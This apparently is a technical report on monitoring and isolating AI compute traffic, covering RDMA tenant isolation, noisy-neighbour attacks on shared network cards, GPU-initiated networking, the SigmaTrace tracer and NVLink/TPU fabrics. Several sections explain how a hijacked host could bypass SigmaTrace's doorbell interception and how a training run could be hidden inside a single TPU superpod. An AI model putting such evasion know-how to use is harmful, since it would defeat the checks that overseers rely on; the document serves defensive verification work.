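Tenants on the same server share a cable, so Bedrock relies on a small program in the host's kernel to tell them apart. The program records which process created each queue pair and replaces the destination number in the process's outgoing packets with the process's own queue pair number. The switch then looks up the one destination matched to that number, so a process can reach only the server queue pair it originally connected to. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove the program, so this part of Bedrock isn't host-independent.

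Bedrock can also limit which addresses a queue pair may read or write, and it restores some of the missing logs. The switch records requests but not the data packets that follow, and it puts eight records into each log packet. In the tests, one processor core on a separate server was enough to receive the logs. On 25 Gb/s cards, Bedrock increased the time per request by about 3% on average.

Bedrock requires programmable switches, which *NeVerMore* (2022) notes are not always available. *NeVerMore* also points out that Bedrock can't tell forged congestion messages from real ones. A switch can't detect an attack that happens inside one server and sends nothing over the network.

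sRDMA, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, puts the check in the network cards instead. Both sides share a secret key for the connection. The sending card uses it to add a code to each packet, and the receiving card rejects packets with the wrong code. A guessed remote key is then useless without the secret, and nobody has to trust the switches. sRDMA can encrypt the data as well. It needs programmable cards, however, and it can't help if an intruder takes over the legitimate client, because that client's card will authenticate the intruder's requests too. Ordinary RDMA still has no built-in authentication or encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), which proposes encrypting the traffic in a switch.

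#### Moving the check or the keys to a DPU

A DPU can check the traffic between tenants on the same server without sending it to a switch or relying on the host's kernel. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built JANUS, which does this on BlueField-3. Ordinary firewall rules use network addresses, ports and the protocol, so they can't let a tenant read a region of memory but not write to it. JANUS adds the queue pair, the operation and the memory address to its rules, and checks every packet against them.

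This is hard to do fast enough. In the tests, JANUS had 300,000 rules of 16 bytes each. At 4.8 MB in total, they do not fit in the 1.5 MB cache that Chang and colleagues identified as critical for the card's data-path accelerator. But most packets in a short period belong to a few connections, so each thread keeps up to 64 recently used rules in its own table, which fits in the thread's 1 KB cache. All packets of a connection go to the same thread, so they stay in order.

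With JANUS, throughput fell from 197 to 195 Gb/s for traffic from a language-model training job, and from 121 to 102 Gb/s for a database workload with many small packets. JANUS added less than 1 µs to the latency of the slowest 1% of packets. The accelerator was about 98% busy in the training test, and 94% busy even without the rules, which may leave little capacity for another inspection program. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the DPUs or switches.

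Zhu and colleagues moved the storage client, the software that requests files from a storage server, off the host and onto a BlueField-3 DPU. The DPU registers the memory, exchanges keys with the storage server and receives the data. Programs on the host therefore have no storage keys to leak, and a hijacked host can't use the keys directly.

Over RDMA, the client was about as fast on the DPU as on a server processor, although the test network was limited to 100 Gb/s. Zhu and colleagues measured only performance and didn't test whether one tenant could access another's files. The prototype puts the data in the DPU's memory rather than the GPU's. A planned extension would deliver them straight to the GPU, but the storage server would need a remote key to GPU memory, so the keys would be a risk there instead.

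### Contention inside the card

Virtual functions look like separate cards to the tenants, but they share the physical card's resources:

- a cache with the state of each connection, such as the next expected sequence number
- tables for translating addresses and checking permissions for registered memory
- a cache of send and receive orders waiting in the queues
- the processing units that handle requests

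According to Wang and colleagues, the ConnectX-6, a common NVIDIA network card, has only about 2 MB of fast memory for the connection and memory records. When this memory is full, the card moves some entries to the server's main memory and fetches them back over PCIe when needed. If one tenant opens many connections, the card may have to fetch entries for almost every packet of another tenant.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect with two servers, each with a BlueField-3. They ran an attacker and a victim in separate containers, each with its own virtual function. The attacker followed the RDMA protocol and used only its own connections, but it opened many of them and sent large numbers of small requests. The victim's throughput fell from 26.6 to 1.6 Gb/s. In a test of the translation cache, the victim's latency rose from 1.6 µs to more than 1,700 µs within 40 seconds.

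The cache is only one cause. In one test, Kim and colleagues gave three victim containers six, three and one queue pairs. Before the attack began, the containers reached 15.9, 8.0 and 2.7 Gb/s, almost exactly 2.65 Gb/s per queue pair. The card appears to alternate between queue pairs rather than tenants, so a tenant can get a larger share by opening more queue pairs. The total of 26.5 Gb/s is far below what BlueField-3 can carry, and the servers had desktop processors, so the losses may be different on a production server.

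Operators can limit each virtual function's bandwidth, but this attack needs little bandwidth, and the attacker's traffic stayed below 5 Gb/s. When Kim and colleagues limited that traffic to 4 Gb/s and gave it low priority, the other containers still lost 73% of their throughput. A bandwidth limit restricts how many bytes are sent per second, but the damage comes from the number of connections, memory regions and requests the card has to handle.

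The harm can also spread beyond the card. An overloaded card sends pause messages that make the device at the other end of the link stop transmitting, which can delay everyone's traffic on that link. Kim and colleagues counted more than 40,000 of these messages in some tests.

Renting whole servers avoids contention on the tenant's own card, but not on the card of a shared storage server. Xing and colleagues cite a finding from *ReDMArk* that one or two machines could cut other clients' read throughput to between an eighth and a tenth of its normal level. A shared cache can also leak information, because a tenant can infer which memory addresses another tenant has used by timing its own requests. Xing and colleagues reproduced such an attack with about 97% accuracy, then used Bedrock's logs to detect and block it.

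### Limiting connections instead of bytes

Wang and colleagues built MTRDMA to limit how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant can create. Programs normally create them through a standard software library. MTRDMA inserts code into this library that checks each request against the tenant's limit, then passes it on or returns an error. It doesn't process the data sent afterwards, so existing connections run at full speed. The check increased the time to create a queue pair from 240 µs to about 276 µs.

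The tests used ConnectX-6 cards on a 100 Gb/s link. In each one, a noisy neighbour overloaded a different part of the card.

| Overloaded resource | Victim alone | With the neighbour, no limits | With the neighbour, MTRDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection state | 91.5 Gb/s | 5.0 Gb/s | 91.5 Gb/s |
| Memory-region tables | 90.4 Gb/s | 21.4 Gb/s | 90.3 Gb/s |
| Receive orders | 92.6 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | 92.6 Gb/s |

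The victim's loss fell from 94.5% to 0.08% in the first test and from 76.3% to 0.1% in the second. Justitia and PeRF, which share out bandwidth without restricting new connections, still left the victim with losses of 87% and 88% in the first test. In an earlier run of the same attack without limits, the link carried only about 38 Gb/s in total, so more than 60% of its capacity was idle while the victim's traffic had almost stopped.

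Wang and colleagues also report that MTRDMA "scales to 256 concurrent tenants", but this comes from a different test, in which 256 processes repeatedly created and destroyed one queue pair each and nobody attacked them. All 253,141 attempts succeeded, which shows that the accounting can keep up, but not that 256 tenants can share a card without slowing one another down. The protection works only if the total number of queue pairs stays below the level at which the cache overflows. Wang and colleagues put that level at 50 to 100 per port on this card, which is too few for 256 tenants to have even one each.

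Limits this low could also disrupt legitimate AI work. If 256 GPUs each had their own card and a direct connection to every other GPU, each card would need 255 queue pairs. Libraries can reduce this number by arranging the GPUs in a ring, but a job that needs all the direct connections would fail to start under a limit of 100.

#### Why MTRDMA depends on the host

MTRDMA's check runs inside the tenant's own program, so a tenant can skip it. Wang and colleagues therefore added two barriers outside the program. One stops programs without the modified library from opening the network card. The other is an existing limit in the Linux kernel on the total number of RDMA objects per tenant. When a tenant bypassed the library and asked for 100 queue pairs, a kernel limit of 20 objects allowed it only nine.

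The kernel limit is too crude to replace MTRDMA because it counts queue pairs and memory regions together. HERD, a database that Wang and colleagues tested, needs two queue pairs and 1,000 memory regions. A limit high enough for HERD would also let an attacker create 100 queue pairs.

Tenants can write to the record of how many objects each of them uses. One tenant could falsify another's record and block its new connections until MTRDMA checks the record against the kernel's count and corrects it, which takes about a second. The attacker could then do it again.

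All of this assumes that the operator controls the host's kernel, which is reasonable for a cloud service that runs customers' containers. The assumption fails when a customer rents the whole server or a virtual machine directly controls its virtual function. MTRDMA depends on the host, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can switch it off. Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to contain tenants rather than a security boundary, and it doesn't address information leaks through shared caches.

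Host-independent limits would have to run on the card or between the card and the host. Wang and colleagues mention Harmonic, a research system in which an FPGA monitors the PCIe bus and can refuse a new queue pair before the card creates it. Kim and colleagues propose HT-Verbs, which would measure each container's use of the card from a DPU and slow down those that use too much, but they haven't built it yet. Google's *1RMA* (2020) attributes the problem to the basic design of RDMA, including its reliance on connections. Its card has no connections, so tenants can't compete for connection state, but operators would have to replace their hardware to use it.

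No mechanism in the table provides all three guarantees, so operators have to combine several.

| Guarantee | Mechanism | Where enforced | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to others' machines | Virtual functions with switch rules | Network card or DPU | Tenants still share the card's caches and firmware |
| | Encapsulated networks (VXLAN) | Host, DPU or network switch | A hijacked host can choose any network if it does the wrapping |
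| | InfiniBand partition keys | Card, and optionally the switch | A hostile card can report a false identity |
| | Slingshot network numbers | Switch for each card, host driver for each program | A hijacked host can use all networks open to its card |
| No access to others' memory | Protection domains, memory windows | Receiving card | Many programs don't use them, and forged packets get the victim's permissions |
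| | Short-lived remote keys | Receiving card | Anyone with an accepted connection can use a stolen key until it expires |
| | Bedrock | Switch, plus the host's kernel for tenants on one server | Needs programmable switches and, within a server, a trustworthy kernel |
| | sRDMA | Cards at both ends | Needs programmable cards and can't stop a hijacked client |
| | JANUS | DPU | Slower with small packets, and depends on a secure DPU |
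| | Storage client on the DPU | DPU | Nobody has tested the isolation |
| No slowing down of others | Bandwidth limits | Card | Don't protect caches or processing units |
| | MTRDMA | Host software and kernel | Fails if an intruder controls the kernel |
| | HT-Verbs | DPU | Only a proposal so far |

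## When the accelerator commands the network card itself

MTRDMA can limit a tenant's connections because programs have to request them through software on the host. Many other monitoring tools also depend on requests from host software to the network card, so they record little when the requests come from the GPU. In GPU-initiated networking, code on the GPU writes the transfer request and rings the card's doorbell, the register that starts the transfer. The host sets up the connection beforehand but takes no part in the transfers.

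### Three ways to send data between GPUs

In the oldest design, the host copies the data from GPU memory into its own memory and sends it from there. Over an ordinary network connection, the operating system also handles every packet. The extra copy and the coordination between the host and the GPU both take time.

GPUDirect RDMA, introduced in 2013, removed the copy by letting the card read GPU memory directly, but a helper thread on the host still submits every transfer to the card. According to NVIDIA, in its NVSHMEM communication library the GPU program writes a short description of the transfer to host memory. The thread turns the description into a request in the card's send queue, also in host memory, and rings the doorbell.

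A halfway step followed in 2016. As Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, explain, GPUs could now trigger transfers, but only those that the host had written out in advance. The third design gives the GPU the rest of the job:

1. The GPU program writes the request in a send queue in GPU memory.
2. It rings the doorbell by writing to the card's register over the PCIe bus.
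3. The card reads both the request and the data from GPU memory, and sends the data.
4. The card reports completion in GPU memory.

The host still creates the queues, registers the memory, gives the GPU access to the doorbell and launches the GPU program. NVIDIA's *DOCA GPUNetIO*, the manual for the underlying software, calls this the configuration phase. Afterwards, a GPU program that runs permanently, like Blink's scheduler, can keep sending data without returning to the host.

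NVSHMEM offered this design first. NCCL, the library that most NVIDIA clusters use to exchange data between GPUs, added it in version 2.28 in 2025, and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.7* labels it experimental. According to NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, Amazon's cloud division later contributed a version for its own network cards. AMD's *Use the RCCL device API and GIN* describes an experimental equivalent in RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, including a variant in which the host still posts the requests.

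### What each observer can see

The table compares the three designs for unencrypted traffic between servers. A library tracer is a program on the host that records calls to communication libraries.

| Observer | Data pass through host memory | GPUDirect RDMA, host gives the order | GPU gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The data, and every packet on an ordinary connection | Setup of connections and memory | Setup, and the launch of the GPU program |
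| Library tracer | Each call, with its size and destination | Each call, and each request to the card | Setup and launch |
| Network card | Every packet through that card, with any RDMA addresses and keys | Same | Same |
| Switch | Flow records, or whole packets if it copies them | Same | Same |
| Passive tap | Every bit on that fibre | Same | Same |

In the second design, the operating system can no longer observe the data, but privileged software on the host could still read the requests because the queue is in host memory. In the third, the queue is in GPU memory, and the library tracer can no longer observe individual transfers. The GPU rings the doorbell with an ordinary memory write that looks like the many others in the same program.

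According to NVIDIA, its NCCL tracing interface covered only the host threads that handle network traffic before version 2.26. It now also reports the progress of operations on the GPU, and version 2.31.2 divides these into synchronisation and computation phases. This helps engineers find out which phase is slow, but it doesn't list transfers. Version 2.31.2 can also measure how long network requests take, but only requests that the host's processor has posted.

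The lower three rows stay the same because an RDMA packet doesn't record whether the host or the GPU ordered it. Methods that rely only on network traffic should therefore keep working. *LLMPrism*, one such method, used one minute of switch records to identify 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 GPUs. It groups GPUs that exchange data, since different jobs don't communicate with each other. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switch, so one job may appear as several groups. To correct for this, the method merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

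*LLMPrism* then uses the sizes of the flows between GPUs to determine how each job divides its work. GPUs that hold successive layers of a model send each other flows of constant size, while GPUs that combine gradients send flows of several sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair of communicating GPUs correctly. It also reconstructs a job's timeline from pauses in the gradient traffic, which mark the end of each training step. For another 1,024-GPU job, this timeline was within 0.3% of the one recorded by software on the host.

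These results depend on regular traffic, and the method distinguishes only these two kinds. The models that made GPU-initiated networking popular also produce a third kind, which varies in size with every batch. Grouping the GPUs into jobs should still work, because the GPUs of one job communicate only with each other. It is less clear whether the method could identify how the job divides its work.

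### Why mixture-of-experts models need the GPU to decide

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight for each token, plus one that processes every token. The experts take up too much memory for one GPU, so operators spread them over many. Each token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, a step called dispatch. The results then return and are added together, a step called combine.

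In a gradient exchange, the host knows in advance which GPUs will communicate and how much they will send. For experts, the destinations depend on the router's choices, which the GPU has only just calculated. The pieces are also small. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCCL-EP*, put one token's activations at about 7 KB, or 7,168 numbers of one byte each. A batch of 4,096 tokens with eight experts each can require up to 32,768 transfers in a single dispatch. To fill a 400 Gb/s link with pieces of this size, a GPU needs

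400 × 10⁹ / (7,168 × 8) ≈ 7 million transfers a second.

NVIDIA measured how many requests each design could handle on servers with A100 GPUs and 200 Gb/s cards. When a host thread issued the requests, the rate levelled off at about 1.7 million per second, regardless of the number of queue pairs. When the GPU issued them, the rate reached 180 million per second, close to the card's limit of 215 million. The test used writes of only 8 bytes, but if the host thread were limited to the same rate with 7 KB pieces, it could fill only a quarter of a 400 Gb/s link.

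The usual way around this limit is to pack many tokens into one large message, which the host can send with a single request. But packing occupies part of the GPU and delays the first tokens. DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek wrote for these models, instead has the GPU request transfers in small groups while it processes other tokens. If a token is going to several GPUs in one server, DeepEP sends one copy over the network and distributes it over NVLink. It also adds up the results within each server before sending them back.

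#### How much the direct path gains

Hamidouche and colleagues at NVIDIA tested NCCL's new functions on a cluster of H100 GPUs. NCCL offers a direct path and a proxy path. On the proxy path, the GPU writes a 64-byte description of each transfer to host memory, and a host thread posts the request. For messages of up to 128 bytes, a round trip took 16.7 µs on the direct path and 18.0 µs through the proxy.

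That difference of about 7% is too small to explain the move to GPU-initiated networking. With the older NVSHMEM library, the host thread was faster, at 16.0 µs compared with 24.3 µs on the direct path. A host thread handles a single message reasonably quickly but becomes a bottleneck when thousands are waiting.

Hamidouche and colleagues also ran DeepEP with both NCCL and NVSHMEM. On 64 GPUs, each library sustained 53 to 54 gigabytes a second over the network when dispatching large batches. For small batches on 16 GPUs, NCCL was 9% faster, at 143 µs against 157 µs. Both libraries used the direct path in these tests, so the results show that NCCL can replace NVSHMEM but not how much a model gains from bypassing the host.

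UCCL-EP is a better comparison. The GPU still decides where each token goes, but it passes a 16-byte command to one of several host threads, which posts the request. The activations stay in GPU memory. On H100 servers with InfiniBand, dispatch in large-batch mode took at most 5% longer than with DeepEP's direct path. UCCL-EP was slightly slower than DeepEP in small-batch mode, which matters for chatbots because decoding uses that mode.

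NVIDIA reports that adding host threads didn't remove the bottleneck in its tests. But Mao and colleagues found a large improvement when they went from one thread to four per GPU, probably because their threads share no data and each has its own queues. Their channel between GPU and host handled about 8 million commands a second, just above the 7 million that a 400 Gb/s link needs. In one serving test, the threads raised the load on the host's main processor from 8% to 22%.

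An operator can let the GPU choose the destinations and still have the host post the requests, with a modest loss of speed. The host threads in UCCL-EP receive the destination, memory offset and size of every transfer, and check that each address is within bounds. They can also slow a GPU by reading its commands more slowly, because the GPU has to wait when its command queue is full. Hamidouche and colleagues list inspection and tracing on the host as an advantage of NCCL's proxy path, whereas the direct path allows only tools that run on the GPU.

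However, whoever runs the job chooses the path. NVIDIA documents a setting that selects the proxy, the direct path or an experimental third option for its Spectrum-X network. Since version 2.31.2, one program can use different paths for different groups of connections. A customer who rents whole servers can choose the direct path even if the operator prefers the proxy.

### SigmaTrace

SigmaTrace records individual transfers while letting programs keep using GPU-initiated networking. Baydamirli and Unat wrote it for the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026 because existing profilers miss these transfers. Tools such as Mycroft and NCCL Inspector follow the host threads, so they record nothing after the GPU program starts. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems shows the program as one solid block. Snoopie could in theory be extended to catch doorbell writes, but it adds code to every memory instruction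 on the GPU, which slows programs far more than SigmaTrace does.

Baydamirli and Unat make use of the fact that every GPU-initiated transfer needs a doorbell write, which has to cross the PCIe bus. SigmaTrace diverts that write through host memory:

1. When a program asks the card's driver for a doorbell, SigmaTrace notes the address.
2. When the program asks for a version of this address that the GPU can use, SigmaTrace returns the address of a 4 KB page in ordinary host memory instead.
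3. The GPU writes to this page in the same way as it would write to the card.
4. A host thread that sleeps until the page changes wakes up. It records the time, the queue pair and the position of the latest request, and starts copying the new requests from GPU memory.
5. The thread writes the same value to the real doorbell, and the card carries out the transfer.
6. Once 128 new requests have accumulated, the thread waits for the copying to finish. It then reads the operation, remote address, remote key and size from each request.

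The payload still travels directly from GPU memory to the card. If the GPU rings the doorbell several times before the thread wakes, the thread finds only the last value, but that value contains a running count, so the thread can work out how many requests are new. A send queue in NVSHMEM has 1,024 slots, which leaves enough time to copy a batch of 128 requests before the GPU reuses their slots. After the program finishes, separate software matches records from different servers and produces a timeline.

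#### What the interception costs

SigmaTrace also records transfers ordered by the host, which requires only the interception of library calls. The two functions have very different costs.

| What SigmaTrace recorded | Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Host software's calls | NCCL AllReduce on 128 GPUs | 1.3% |
| Host software's calls | RCCL AllReduce on 1,024 GPUs | Under 2% |
| Nothing, but it forwarded each doorbell write | Single small operations on 4 GPUs | 2–4% |
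| Doorbell writes and the contents of the requests | Single small operations on 4 GPUs | 22–46% |
| Doorbell activity in a complete program | Graph search on 4 GPUs | 11.5% |

The first two figures are for exchanges ordered by the host, so they don't include doorbell interception. They also come from favourable settings. With 1 MB messages on the NVIDIA cluster, the slowdown was less than 1.5% in the default mode but 8 to 13% when recording every event. With 128 MB messages, the most detailed mode kept the slowdown within 2% but produced 81 GB of records and two billion events. The RCCL test also used 128 MB messages, and its slowdown was no larger than the normal variation between runs.

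Forwarding a doorbell write adds well under a microsecond to an operation that takes 15 to 20 µs. Most of the overhead comes from copying the requests out of GPU memory and reading them.

Baydamirli and Unat consider their doorbell test a worst case because all four GPUs shared one network card and couldn't use NVLink. But the test was easy in another respect, since a single GPU thread issued one operation at a time and waited for it to finish. At 15 µs per operation, each GPU could issue at most 67,000 operations a second. Filling a 400 Gb/s link with 7 KB tokens would take about a hundred times as many. One doorbell write can signal several requests, which reduces the load on the host thread, but the thread would still have to copy and read every request. SigmaTrace's overhead for a mixture-of-experts model that uses GPU-initiated networking is unknown.

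#### What SigmaTrace found

In the graph search, the doorbell records revealed an imbalance between GPUs that Nsight Systems did not show. Baydamirli and Unat had divided a social network with 4.8 million members and 68 million links among four GPUs. Nsight Systems showed four unbroken blocks of activity that started and ended at almost the same time. SigmaTrace showed that the GPU with the best-connected members sent far more traffic at the start. It also showed that at one barrier, where all the GPUs had to wait for one another, the last GPU arrived 30 seconds after the first. An engineer could use this to divide the social network more evenly.

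The second case is closer to a commercial AI service. Baydamirli and Unat ran DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H200 GPUs in four servers and sent it 200 requests from a collection of chatbot conversations. Excluding startup and weight-loading traffic, the busiest server sent 2.13 times as much data as the least busy. One server sent 15.9 GB to another and received 12.3 GB back. The traffic was probably uneven because some GPUs processed more tokens than others, even though the software was supposed to spread the requests evenly.

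This model used ordinary NCCL operations initiated by the host, so the 2.13-fold difference was not measured on GPU-initiated traffic. Byte counters on the network cards or switches should have shown much the same imbalance between servers, if nothing else was using the links. SigmaTrace can also attribute the bytes to individual GPUs and queue pairs, which helps the operator find the cause.

### Why SigmaTrace doesn't protect against a hostile host

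SigmaTrace works only if the software on the host allows it to. It loads into the program it monitors and intercepts function calls as the program sets up its connections. It misses calls to functions built into the program rather than loaded from a shared library. For GPU-initiated traffic, it currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs with NVIDIA's Mellanox network cards.

These limits are acceptable for an operator diagnosing a slow job, who can start the job with SigmaTrace and has no reason to falsify the result. But an intruder who controls the host could start a program without SigmaTrace or change SigmaTrace's records. The intruder could also bypass the substitute page, since the GPU writes to it only because SigmaTrace supplied its address, and the hardware doesn't prevent the host from giving the GPU access to the real doorbell.

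A customer who rents a whole server, or an operator who has to supply records to an inspector, could evade SigmaTrace in the same ways. Comparing the records with byte counts from a switch outside the host's control could reveal large gaps, although headers and retransmissions would prevent an exact match.

A host-independent version would have to observe the doorbell from outside the host's software. Harmonic, the research system that monitors the PCIe bus with an FPGA, is in a suitable position to do this, though its purpose is to keep tenants from overloading a card. The network card could also log each request it reads from GPU memory. Either device would need to keep up with millions of requests a second, and the host's administrator must not be able to reconfigure it.

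### What the network card can still do

The GPU can bypass the host's processor, but it still needs a network card to send data over the network. The card reads every request and handles every packet, so it can count the traffic, restrict which machines may communicate and copy packets for analysis, whether the GPU or the processor submitted the request. The receiving card still checks the remote key and the protection domain before it writes to memory.

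Expert traffic gives a monitor on the card only slightly more packets to process than a stream of large packets does. Each 7 KB token fills one large packet and most of another, so 7 million tokens a second make 14 million packets, compared with 12 million for a stream of large packets at 400 Gb/s. A GPU program can also send much smaller messages, as NVIDIA showed with 180 million writes a second. Small packets slowed JANUS, the DPU firewall for RDMA, so a program that deliberately sends tiny messages could also strain a monitor on the card.

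The card has the addresses and the bytes but no information about what the bytes represent. It can record that a GPU wrote 7,168 bytes to a certain address in another GPU's memory, but whether that address is a slot for a token's activations or part of a buffer for something else is determined by software on the two GPUs. The sequence of transfers may help identify the data, since activations go out and results come back after a pause, but a monitor would have to learn this pattern for each model and batch size.

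GPU-initiated networking can also conflict with security measures elsewhere in the server. NVIDIA requires BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 to be in NIC mode to communicate directly with the GPU, which rules out running a firewall on BlueField-3's Arm cores. With BlueField Astra, a separate DPU can still set the rules for the network cards that the GPUs use.

Some servers with x86 processors also need changes to their PCIe settings. In its manual, NVIDIA tells administrators to disable Access Control Services, a feature that can force traffic between two devices to pass through a central checkpoint. If packets still don't arrive, NVIDIA suggests disabling the IOMMU as well. Both changes weaken the server's protection against faulty or hijacked devices.

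Even a network card that records every request cannot record everywhere the data go. When DeepEP sends one copy of a token to a server, the sending and receiving cards record that transfer. The receiving GPU then passes the token to neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, and neither card can record which GPUs receive it.

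## Traffic that never reaches a network card

When a GPU passes a token to its neighbours over NVLink, the data stay on the scale-up fabric, the links inside the server, rack or pod. Programs use this fabric much like ordinary memory. Once the host makes part of one GPU's memory available to another GPU, a program on the second GPU can read and write that memory directly. The hardware turns each access into packets on the NVLink cables. The program doesn't post a request to a network card or ring its doorbell, so a tool like SigmaTrace has nothing to intercept.

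In NVIDIA's current racks, copper cables connect every GPU to a set of NVLink switches, which forward packets between any two GPUs. A DPU in the same rack can't inspect this traffic because it isn't on the path, and it would be far too slow anyway. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture* gives the NVLink capacity of a Vera Rubin rack as 260 terabytes a second. The rack also holds 18 BlueField-4 DPUs, each of which can enforce policies at 800 Gb/s:

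18 × 800 Gb/s = 14.4 Tb/s = 1.8 terabytes a second.

NVIDIA's NVLink bandwidth figures are the sum of both directions, but even in one direction the fabric has 72 times the bandwidth of all the DPUs combined.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the two chips used in Google's TPU pods. The TPU 8t, for training, is connected in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each chip has direct links to its neighbours and relays data for chips further away. The TPU 8i, for serving models, is mounted four to a board, with eight boards in a group. Copper cables connect the boards in a group, and optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light without reading the data, connect up to 36 groups. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, each TPU 8t can send 19.2 Tb/s over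 the scale-up fabric and 400 Gb/s to the outside, a ratio of 48 to one.

An ordinary network tap on the fibres between racks or pods misses this traffic too, because it copies only what leaves the fabric.

### How large the fabrics are

The table lists the number of accelerators that one scale-up fabric can join, as of late 2026.

| System | Accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Server with Hopper GPUs | 8 | In use |
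| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | In full production |
| NVIDIA Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra GPUs | 144 | Planned for 2027, reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 (eight racks) | 576 | Announced, but may be late or rare |
| NVIDIA Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | Announced |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,024 active | Announced in April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | Announced in April 2026 |

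NVIDIA's customers can currently get at most 72 GPU packages per rack. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud already run Rubin racks. The same rack appears in older documents as NVL144, but NVIDIA later changed the name without changing the number of GPU packages.

The date of the next step, the Kyber rack, is disputed. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to be more than a year late, according to *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026). The problem is a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack and is hard to manufacture. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. NVIDIA responded that its product roadmap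 had not changed, according to *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (TechNews, 2026).

NVIDIA plans to make its fabrics larger. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes the planned 576- and 1,152-GPU systems as spanning several racks, with optical links built into the chip packages. The next version of NVLink will connect more GPUs but keep the current 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026).

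### Why a larger fabric hides more

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model runs on 64 GPUs, and each GPU sends equal amounts of data to the other 63. In servers with eight GPUs, seven of those 63 are in the same server and 56 are elsewhere, so network cards handle 56/63, or 89%, of the traffic, before any savings from sending a single copy to each server. In a 72-GPU rack, all 64 GPUs fit on the same NVLink fabric, and network cards handle none of the traffic. A monitor on the network cards would therefore record most of the exchange in the first setup and none of it in the second.

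Prefill and decode can also share a rack, in which case KV caches may move over NVLink as well. A network card would then record little besides prompts, answers and reads from storage.

A whole training run could finish inside a TPU pod, as nacicankaya warns, and a TPU 8t superpod has plenty of room for one. Each chip has 216 GB of memory, so 9,600 chips have about 2,070 terabytes. A common training method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and related records:

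10¹² parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes.

A model with a trillion parameters would thus take up less than 1% of the superpod's memory, plus whatever its activations need. The largest runs still use several superpods to finish sooner. Google's separate scale-out network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 superpods, and carries the gradients exchanged between superpods. An operator who wanted to hide a run could keep it inside a single superpod, but it would take longer.

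### What the fabric's own equipment offers

The operator can still observe this traffic because the fabric's own equipment monitors it. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* lists three NVLink switch programs, which collect telemetry, manage the fabric and control its settings. According to NVIDIA, the switch software also works with Prometheus and Grafana, two common tools for storing and displaying measurements. Switch telemetry normally includes bytes sent and received per port, transmission errors, failed links and temperatures. According to NAND Research, Google's equipment also detects faulty links between TPUs and routes traffic around them.

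Byte counts can reveal blatantly false declarations. If an operator declares that a rack runs only small models, each on its own GPU, there should be hardly any NVLink traffic, so hundreds of terabytes a second would contradict the declaration. But the same count could come from training a large model or serving one, because 50 MB of activations raises a counter exactly as much as 50 MB of gradients. The timing of the traffic gives further clues if the operator reads the counters often enough.

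By default, all GPUs on an NVLink fabric can communicate, but an administrator can divide them into partitions with no NVLink path between them. Each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time. NVIDIA says each link then belongs to a single tenant. This separates tenants more strongly than virtual functions on a shared network card do. Google's optical circuit switches can similarly divide a pod into slices of any size or shape, according to ServeTheHome.

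How well a partition withstands a hijacked host depends on where its controls are. In the newer racks, administrators set partitions through a controller or the switch's own command line, so an attacker who hijacks a host can't change them without also being able to log in there. Older servers are weaker because their switches depend, as NVIDIA explains, on a driver and a privileged program called Fabric Manager, which normally run on the server's own host.

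Many clusters may not use partitions. NVIDIA advises that the job scheduler and IMEX, a service that coordinates memory sharing between servers, often isolate workloads well enough. IMEX runs on the hosts, so this advice is better suited to operators who trust their hosts than to those who rent out whole servers. Changing partitions also disrupts running jobs, and NVIDIA recommends doing it during a maintenance window.

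Partitions could make hidden traffic observable. If an operator split a 72-GPU rack into groups of four, any job using more than four GPUs would have to send data through network cards, where a DPU or tap could record it. The job would lose much of the speed that the customer bought the rack for, and an inspector would need proof that nobody had changed the partitions afterwards. The inspector still could not see the data that GPUs exchange within a group, either from the partitions or from byte counts.

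### Copying traffic from copper links

A monitor has to copy the signal to obtain the data. This is difficult on copper because the fastest links send two bits at a time as one of four voltage levels, at 224 Gb/s per wire pair. The signal can lose up to 45 decibels in transit, leaving about 1/30,000 of its power. Reading it requires a chip that reconstructs the original levels, so copper has no equivalent of a cheap optical splitter. In the research note on network taps, nicacankaya considers two workarounds.

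One way to monitor this traffic is to add a monitoring output to the switch chip. The switch already converts the incoming signal into bits to forward it, so extra circuits could copy a sample of those bits to a separate port. nacicankaya compares the additional chip area to that of the test circuits manufacturers already include, and expects no delay to the live traffic. But current switches don't have such an output, and only the switch's designer, NVIDIA in the case of NVLink, can add one. In a TPU 8t superpod, the chips relay the data themselves instead of using a packet switch, so Google would have to put the output in the TPU.

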